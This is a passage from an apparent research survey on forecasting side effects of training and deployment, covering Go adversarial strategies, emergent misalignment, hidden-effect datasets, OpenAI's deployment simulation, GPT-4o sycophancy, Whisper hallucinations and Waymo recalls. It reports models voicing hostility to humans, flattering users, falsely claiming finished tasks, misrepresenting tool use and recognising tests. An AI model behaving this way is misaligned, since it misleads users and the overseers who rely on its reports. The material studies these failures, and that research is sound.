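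Two events in 2026 bear on the question, but neither was a controlled test. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing strange, chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. In July the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start, that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and that he won the deciding game with solid, cautious play, so his victory is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under those conditions, not about the ring weakness.

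### Are such inputs too artificial to matter?

With images, these failures rarely happen by chance. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, and a camera will not produce the required pattern of pixels by accident. But *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that a single faint pattern can make a network mislabel most natural images, and that the same pattern often works on other networks too.

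The objection is much weaker for Go, because every move in the winning games was legal and the input was an ordinary board. Other programs also share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the ring opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but an opponent that amateurs can beat should not win any games against such programs. People using the strategy by hand have beaten both programs, as well as two others called FineArt and Sai. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) similarly tests networks that continue chess games, using an attacker that plays only legal moves and picks the ones most likely to draw an illegal reply. *AutoDojo* (2026) illustrates that people can still find hostile prompts that make language models misbehave.

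A failure can be rare in ordinary use and still be easy to cause on purpose. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before their search found it. A failure rate estimated from those years of play would have been close to zero, but the rate was over 90% against Pelrine, who knew what to look for.

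## Fine-tuning experiments where narrow training has broad effects

Developers routinely fine-tune a finished model, changing its weights to adapt it to a new use. The effect on a benchmark chosen in advance is fairly predictable, but effects that nobody thought to measure are much harder to foresee. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in more than 1,300 ways and forecast its score on the MMLU benchmark from 24 features, 14 describing the dataset and 10 taken from a trial run of 100 steps. In 370 runs left out of the fit, 95.1% of the forecasts were within 3 percentage points of the true score.

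### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

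The experiment included three controls. Training on secure code did not produce the misalignment. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, and the insecure-code model still refused most such requests, so the two kinds of training have different effects. In the third control, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching, and the misalignment almost disappeared.

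The code was the same in both datasets, so it cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers matters, since hiding a security hole from a novice is malicious and supplying one on request is not. A referee quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* proposed a simpler explanation, that the model responds to the request as a strong harmless cue. The control shows that context matters but cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

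Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible results, which included the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising they would find each. By the team's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking them this way gives better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they would have guessed the results. But the researchers rated surprise rather than estimating probabilities, so the survey doesn't show how far off a numerical forecast would have been.

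Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on about 15,000 number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question's format resembled that of the training data. Follow-up work summarised in the *Peer Review File* found misalignment rates of 48% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice.

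The effect is well established, but its size depends on many details, so these rates may not carry over to a new case. The referees pointed out that on a second set of questions, fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less, although GPT-4.1 later had a much higher one. In one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, or at least 25% of the medical advice was bad, so a few careless examples in a large dataset would probably not cause it. Wen and colleagues found that the effect also differs between checkpoints of the same model, OLMo3. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and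 recovery.

### Why training finds the general solution

Evans, who worked on *Emergent Misalignment*, described a likely mechanism in a talk (2025). A helpful assistant would rarely write insecure code without saying so, while a malicious one often would. Training can therefore raise the probability of the insecure code by making the assistant slightly more malicious at each step. The model only needs to be malicious when it writes code, but the dataset has no examples of good behaviour elsewhere, so training doesn't penalize the model for becoming malicious more generally.

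This explains how training can reach the general solution, but not why it reaches that one rather than the narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions. They found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets arrive at the same direction in their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. Researchers can use this direction to increase or reduce misalignment. The team also produced a model that misbehaves only in the narrow domain, by training it with an added loss term (KL divergence) that penalises changes in its output probabilities. So the model can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

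The general solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one and is less affected when the weights are disturbed. The general direction also has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its original training data. Soligo and colleagues conclude that the general solution is more efficient and more stable.

A hypothetical example shows why efficiency matters in gradient descent. Suppose a model can reduce its loss by moving its weights in a general direction, where the slope is −3, or in a narrow direction at right angles to it, where the slope is −1. The first step moves the weights three times as far in the general direction. Because the fall in loss is the distance times the slope, this movement reduces the loss nine times as much as the movement in the narrow direction. Both slopes shrink as the loss approaches its minimum, so little gradient remains to move the weights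 toward the narrow solution.

This account is convincing for datasets already known to cause the effect, but we can't yet use it to predict whether a new dataset will. Soligo and colleagues had to train both solutions to compare them, and someone with a new dataset may not know which general trait to look for.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) makes a more testable prediction about how far a behaviour will spread. Across four behaviours and two models, behaviour learned under a fixed system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) spread less when that prompt was further from the model's default character, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. The pattern fits another result of Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code only after a trigger word was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

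### How far a known trait spreads

The effect of narrow training on other behavior can follow a regular pattern once researchers know which trait to measure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five language models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about that subject and others. They plotted the rate on the trained subject against the rate on each other subject, using the probit scale that Miller and colleagues had used for accuracy on old and new images. For each pair of subjects, models from different families fell close to one line. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening the unsafe behavior the model learned on the trained subject.

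Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions, and further training raises the medical rate to 84%. The do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 36% at a slope of 0.63 and about 26% at a slope of 0.37.

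To test the lines as forecasts, the team left out each model in turn and predicted its results from the others. The predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The forecasts are useful, but they require other models already fine-tuned on the same data and the new model's own rate on the subject it was trained on. They could not have revealed emergent misalignment to someone who had not thought to test a coding model with questions about humanity.

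### Forecasts from the dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to detect hidden effects before any fine-tuning. They used datasets that make a model favour something, such as pandas, even though people and language models had screened out every example that seemed related to it. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on each training example and record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
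2. Average these over all the examples, which gives one list of numbers h for each layer.
3. Ask the original model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and replace its activations a with a + α·h as it answers. The constant α sets the strength of the push.
4. Count how often it names the panda. This is the forecast for the fine-tuned model.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named each favourite.

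| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

For pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast was 23.2% and the result was 63.4%. The method got the direction of the change right in this case and in three of the four cases in the table, but it badly underestimated the largest changes. One likely reason is that fine-tuning builds up an effect over thousands of examples, while this method applies a single push. A stronger push doesn't solve the problem, because in the Reagan test the model began to produce nonsense when α reached about 3.

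The forecasts also depend partly on hindsight, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who had not yet fine-tuned the model would not know which value to choose. Still, a keyword search and a GPT-4o review of the data both found nothing, so the activations do contain information that those checks did not find.

Reading the training data to predict the effects of fine-tuning works better when the data contain visible faults. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 questions of the form "would fine-tuning this model on this dataset significantly increase this failure?" A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when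 asked directly.

The team reached 0.80 by splitting the prediction into two steps. First, an AI system reads a sample of the dataset and rates how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question, and how strongly they push it towards any failure at all. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the original model already shows it. The team tested this on stronger models and different datasets from those used to fit the formula. But the rating for failures in general contributed most of the predictive power, and the researchers had deliberately put bad behaviour into most of the datasets, so much of the success may come from recognising bad data. The failures were also answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation.

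In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) deliberately made datasets whose side effects are hard to predict. In one of their methods, a language model writes a description of a dataset, and another program generates about 150 examples from it and fine-tunes a small model on them. The search keeps descriptions whose examples look ordinary but produce a chosen side effect that AI judges fail to guess, then makes small changes to the best ones and repeats. This method and three others produced 6,575 datasets for eight side effects, such as resisting shutdown.

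In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers identified a side effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The model's score is well above the near-chance scores in *Alignment Forecasting*, probably because recognising which behaviour a dataset encourages is easier than judging whether the effect will be large enough to count in a particular model. The researchers' 63% is weak evidence of how well people would do on ordinary datasets, because the search selected for data that mislead readers. Such data can still arise by accident. For example, a set of business-skills examples made a released Claude model less honest.

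### Forecasts from one value to another

Developers also fine-tune models to make them more honest or kind, and this can change other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 66 values from the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models. They trained four base models on each of 49 values separately, using two training methods. They gave every model scenarios in which two values conflict and scored how often it acted on each value.

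If a is the original model's score on some value and a′ is the score after training on another, the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so it counts as 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the starting score, so it counts as −0.5. This gives a 49-by-66 table of effects for each model and training method.

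The forecasting methods all turn each value into a list of numbers and predict a larger effect when two lists are more alike. The simplest uses a standard text-comparison program on the written descriptions of the values. One of the methods based on activations works as follows:

1. Have the base model write answers to a set of prompts, some supporting the value and some opposing it.
2. Run the model on both kinds of answer and average its activations for each.
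3. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction that represents the value inside the model.
4. Measure the angle between the directions for two values. A smaller angle predicts a larger positive effect.

The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true effects, compared with 0.05 for the written descriptions. Two values can be described in similar words and still require different behaviour, and the activations come from examples of behaviour.

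An angle is the same in both directions, but training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated the highest correlation any symmetrical forecast could reach, by comparing the true table with a version that averages the two directions, and got 0.89. This limit is too high because it treats chance variation in the measurements as predictable. Even if the effects in the two directions were unrelated, it would be about 0.7, since each effect makes up half of its own average. A correlation of 0.45 is a real improvement, but it leaves most individual effects uncertain.

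Trying the training on other models predicts its effects better than asking a model to forecast them. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits and measured the changes in the other traits. The changes in the other models predicted the changes in a new model with a correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait, without training it, gave predictions with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was at most 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.23 for one model's forecasts of its own changes.

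Some of the effects were counterintuitive. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The side effects also depended on the training method, and those of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of training on examples. An experiment on a smaller model is therefore most useful when it uses the planned training method. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

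### Data attribution

Data attribution predicts how a model's output would change if some of its training examples were removed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that such predictions can be almost exact. Give each training example i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means normal training and 0 means the example is absent. Let f(w) be one output of the finished model, such as its loss on a particular test question. The derivative of f with respect to w_i, called the influence of example i, measures how much the output would change if training gave that example slightly more weight. The predicted effect of removing a set S of examples is then

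change in f ≈ −(sum of the influences of the examples in S)

For instance, if three examples have influences of −0.02, 0.01 and −0.03 on a test loss of 0.50, removing all three should raise it to 0.54.

The hard part is calculating the influences, because an example seen early in training affects every later step. Earlier methods approximate this chain of effects. MAGIC follows it exactly:

1. Train the model and save enough information to reconstruct every step.
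2. Calculate how the chosen output depends on the final weights.
3. Go back one step, and work out how each example in that batch affected the output through the change it made to the weights.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions of each example.

Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random sets of examples, retrained the models and compared the results with the predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

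MAGIC succeeds where intuition fails partly because it doesn't depend on interpreting the data. A person sees no link between a security flaw and an opinion about humanity, but the derivative includes any link that the training steps created. The problem is also easier because Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting weights and data order fixed, which removes the randomness that makes two runs differ, and they predict the effects of small changes to a completed run.

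Calculating influences also requires that small changes to the data have small, steady effects, which is not true of all training. One remedy is to calculate influences only after the first few hundred training steps. This fits with what Kwok and colleagues found, that networks are extremely sensitive to changes at the very start of training and much less so soon afterwards.

Compute is another limit, because each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes. They use each pass to measure a weighted combination of many outputs, then estimate the influences on each output from a few such combinations. On an image network and a small language model, their estimates were better than those of other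 methods given the same number of passes.

Betley and colleagues could not have used MAGIC to predict the broad effects of their fine-tuning in advance, because it needs a finished training run and an output to examine. Its predictions also get worse as more data is removed, and are clearly weaker when 20% is removed. Predicting the full effect of the insecure code would mean removing all 6,000 examples, which is far outside the range where the method is accurate.

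## Behaviour of deployed systems, predicted and observed

Researchers designed many of the datasets in those fine-tuning experiments to induce unwanted behaviour. A developer about to release an ordinary update instead needs to predict how often each kind of unwanted behaviour will occur in real use. OpenAI has made such predictions and compared them with what happened. Other evidence comes from failures that developers discovered only after release.

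### Replaying earlier conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method. It reuses conversations that people had with the model already in service:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
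3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, false claims of having finished a task, and encouragement of emotional dependence. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use.

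Using real conversations also helps because models can often recognise purpose-built tests and may then behave differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of purpose-built tests.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

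OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
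|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating things its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The rate of this behaviour rose to 21 times the forecast, although the simulation had predicted a fall.

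Overall, the method predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among rates of disallowed content that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the hard prompts, so the test predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the scores are closer, at 20 of 27 for the method and 16 of 27 for the test.

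A forecaster can also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. On the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, that assumption also has a median error of about a factor of 1.5. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse. It was closer on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5. However, nobody knows before release which rates will change, and choosing those that did favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong on them by at least that factor.

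The first set of forecasts, the only one made wholly before release, was not clearly better than either alternative (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the hard prompts). The evidence therefore supports using the simulation to warn of large changes, but not yet to estimate each rate precisely.

### Sources of error

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations to separate errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in what users write. Because the conversations were the same, any difference in rates had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which it has since corrected.

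Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, programs and websites that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A third model then compared pairs of real and simulated records, and at first it mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. After the team gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but the rates of behaviour it predicts can still be wrong.

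The way people use the models also changes. They may give a more capable model new kinds of work, and old conversations contain no examples of requests that only a new feature makes possible. Even while the same model was in service, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more over time than it did from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might make the predictions more accurate.

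### A test with public conversations

Because outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

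Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which offer few occasions for such behaviour. Replaying them with GPT-5.1 still produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations came from much older models.

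### The statistics of rare failures

No simulation can measure a failure that never appears in its sample. Suppose each reply independently has a probability p of containing some failure. The chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 100,000 replies without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. One user would rarely see a failure at that rate, but the developer of a widely used model would have to deal with many. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user sent one message a week, that rate would produce 15,000 failures a week.

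A failure rate estimated from a few observed cases is also imprecise. Three failures in 100,000 replies give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three through chance alone.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit after a clean sample doubles to 6 in 100,000. New kinds of failure are harder to find, because nobody has written a grader for them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times. With 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the detection threshold was about 2.9 in 100,000. If the audit had needed only one case of a single kind, the threshold would have been 0.4 in 100,000.

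Enlarging the sample soon becomes impractical for the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Testers can instead sample more heavily where failures are likely, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. If a failure occurred only in the 1% of conversations about a particular subject, 100,000 replies from that 1% without a failure would limit the overall rate to about 3 in 10 million. This limit depends on the assumption that the failure never occurs elsewhere.

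### Failures reported after release

A case report can prove that a failure happens, and sometimes why, but not how often. Surprising events are also more likely to be reported. If a company makes 100 updates and withdraws one, the withdrawn update will get a public explanation and the other 99 will attract little notice. Someone who read only such explanations would greatly overestimate how often updates fail. But failures that users cannot see, or do not mind, may never be reported.

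#### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and endorsed their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had tested the model on mathematics, programming, general helpfulness and safety. Expert staff had also talked with it, and a small number of users had tried it in a comparison with the existing version.

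None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Most scores were good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, since people often like being flattered and it would only have measured their approval more precisely.

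OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Experiments by Gao and colleagues had already shown that optimising an imperfect reward too far lowers true quality, but OpenAI could not have used their formula to predict that the decline would appear as flattery.

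#### Invented text in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Allison Koenecke and co-authors used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence or implying false authority.

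The word error rate is poorly suited to detecting hallucinated text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so the usual comparison does not apply. Even when speech is present, the average can hide the problem. If 100 clips contain 20 words each and the recogniser adds a ten-word sentence to one of them, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point, the same as for ten harmless one-word errors spread over ten clips.

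Part of the cause is that Whisper predicts each piece of text from the text it has already written as well as from the sound. Once it starts a sentence over silence or noise, it can continue fluently with little support from the recording. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compares such sounds to accidental adversarial examples. Whisper includes rules meant to catch some failures, but they miss some of these.

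How often Whisper produces text for recordings without speech depends heavily on the recordings. In one earlier experiment, its large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of speechless clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for large-v3 on another set, and 72.6% for a smaller version. These figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use, where most recordings contain speech. Other recognisers also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them did so for 25% to 36% of noise recordings.

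Once researchers could test whether a speech recogniser invents text for audio that contains no speech, they could reduce this failure. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing it by over 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

#### Driverless cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The cars already had a feature that makes them move when they block a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in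 the bus's way, and the car drove on.

As with GPT-4o, the failure arose from a combination of parts, one of which had already been in use without causing it. The report does not say which school-bus tests the August release had passed, or whether the changed predictor was a trained network. The case is therefore evidence about a complex deployed system, but only weak evidence about gradient descent.

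Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September through its own monitoring. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The effect of the repair was also hard to predict. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the repair.

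Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car's software prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation never fitted many of the incidents on video, in which the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down.

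The number of known incidents depends on how closely the cars are observed. NHTSA opened its first inquiry after a single media report from Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. The Austin bus carried cameras that record passing vehicles, and a school district without them would have much less evidence of the same behaviour. The count is also weak evidence of whether the cars are worse than human drivers, since five other vehicles passed the same bus during the January incident.

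The size of a recall does not indicate how often a fault occurs. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after one car drove into floodwater (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Another recall followed events that included seven cars entering motorway lanes under construction near San Francisco in one day (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Cars that run the same software and meet the same road layout tend to fail together, so they are not independent trials. A fleet can drive a long way without incident and then have several failures in a day, so counting every trip as a separate test would make the 3/n limit too low.

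## Comparisons across domains and the question of common limits

Waymo's cars can fail together because they all run the same software. Networks from different developers have different weights, but nearly all of them learn by gradient descent from large datasets, so they might share weaknesses too. Whether they must share a particular weakness depends on its cause.

### Four sources of a limit

A limit can come from the objective (the loss or reward), the optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights), the finite amount of data, or the architecture. Suppose a network keeps failing at some task. In principle, one could find the cause by looking for weights that would do the task well and comparing their loss with that of the trained network:

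1. If no weights do the task well, the cause is the architecture.
2. If good weights exist but their loss is no lower, even on unlimited data of the same kind, the cause is the objective or the kind of data.
3. If their loss is lower on unlimited data but not on the training set, the cause is finite data.
4. If their loss is lower on the training set too, and training still misses them, the cause is the optimiser.

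*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a limit set by architecture. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its input is only "out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

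Nobody can search all the weights of a large network, so in practice researchers change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

| Suspected source | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Objective | Train the same network on the same data for a different loss or reward |
| Optimiser | Reach the same training loss by another method, such as random search |
| Finite data | Add fresh examples from the same source |
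| Architecture | Train a different design on the same data |

Of the possible causes of common limits, the optimiser is the hardest to test, because other methods are far less efficient for large networks. Researchers have swapped architectures more often. For example, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not remove its weakness to ring attacks.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails at the intended task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. In vision, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes, a network may recognise an object by its background or texture and then mislabel it in a new setting. People can also create shortcuts deliberately by adding faint, easily learned patterns to pictures,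 and networks trained on these pictures do very badly on ordinary ones. In control, the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had also learned a shortcut.

For language, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tests models trained to answer questions about story characters' thoughts and feelings, using small edits that reverse the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". In two comparisons, the edits lowered accuracy by 17% and 14% for models trained on example answers, but by only 8% and 5% for models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Most of the remaining errors after reinforcement learning came from edits that had left the right answer unclear. Both methods use gradient descent, so gradient descent alone cannot explain the larger drop. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because in reinforcement learning a model also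 learns from text it wrote itself.

Shortcuts appear in every domain, but they are weak evidence of a limit specific to neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe related problems in animal psychology and education, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. When two rules fit the training data equally well, no learner can tell from the data alone which one its teacher meant. The training method influences which rule a network learns, but better data can remove the ambiguity, as varying the coin's position during training largely did in the game CoinRun.

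### Loss of plasticity

Networks that have to keep learning provide a stronger case against the optimiser. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long series of changing tasks, using ImageNet pictures and reinforcement learning. The networks gradually lost their ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happened across many variations in the network and the learning algorithm. It differs from the forgetting seen in Oware, where agents lost old knowledge, because these networks became worse at learning anything new.

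The fix also suggests that the optimiser caused the problem. Dohare and colleagues kept the networks learning with continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a small share of the least-used neurons. The architecture and the tasks stay the same, so neither can have prevented learning. Plain gradient descent starts with varied random weights but has no step that restores this variety once training has removed it.

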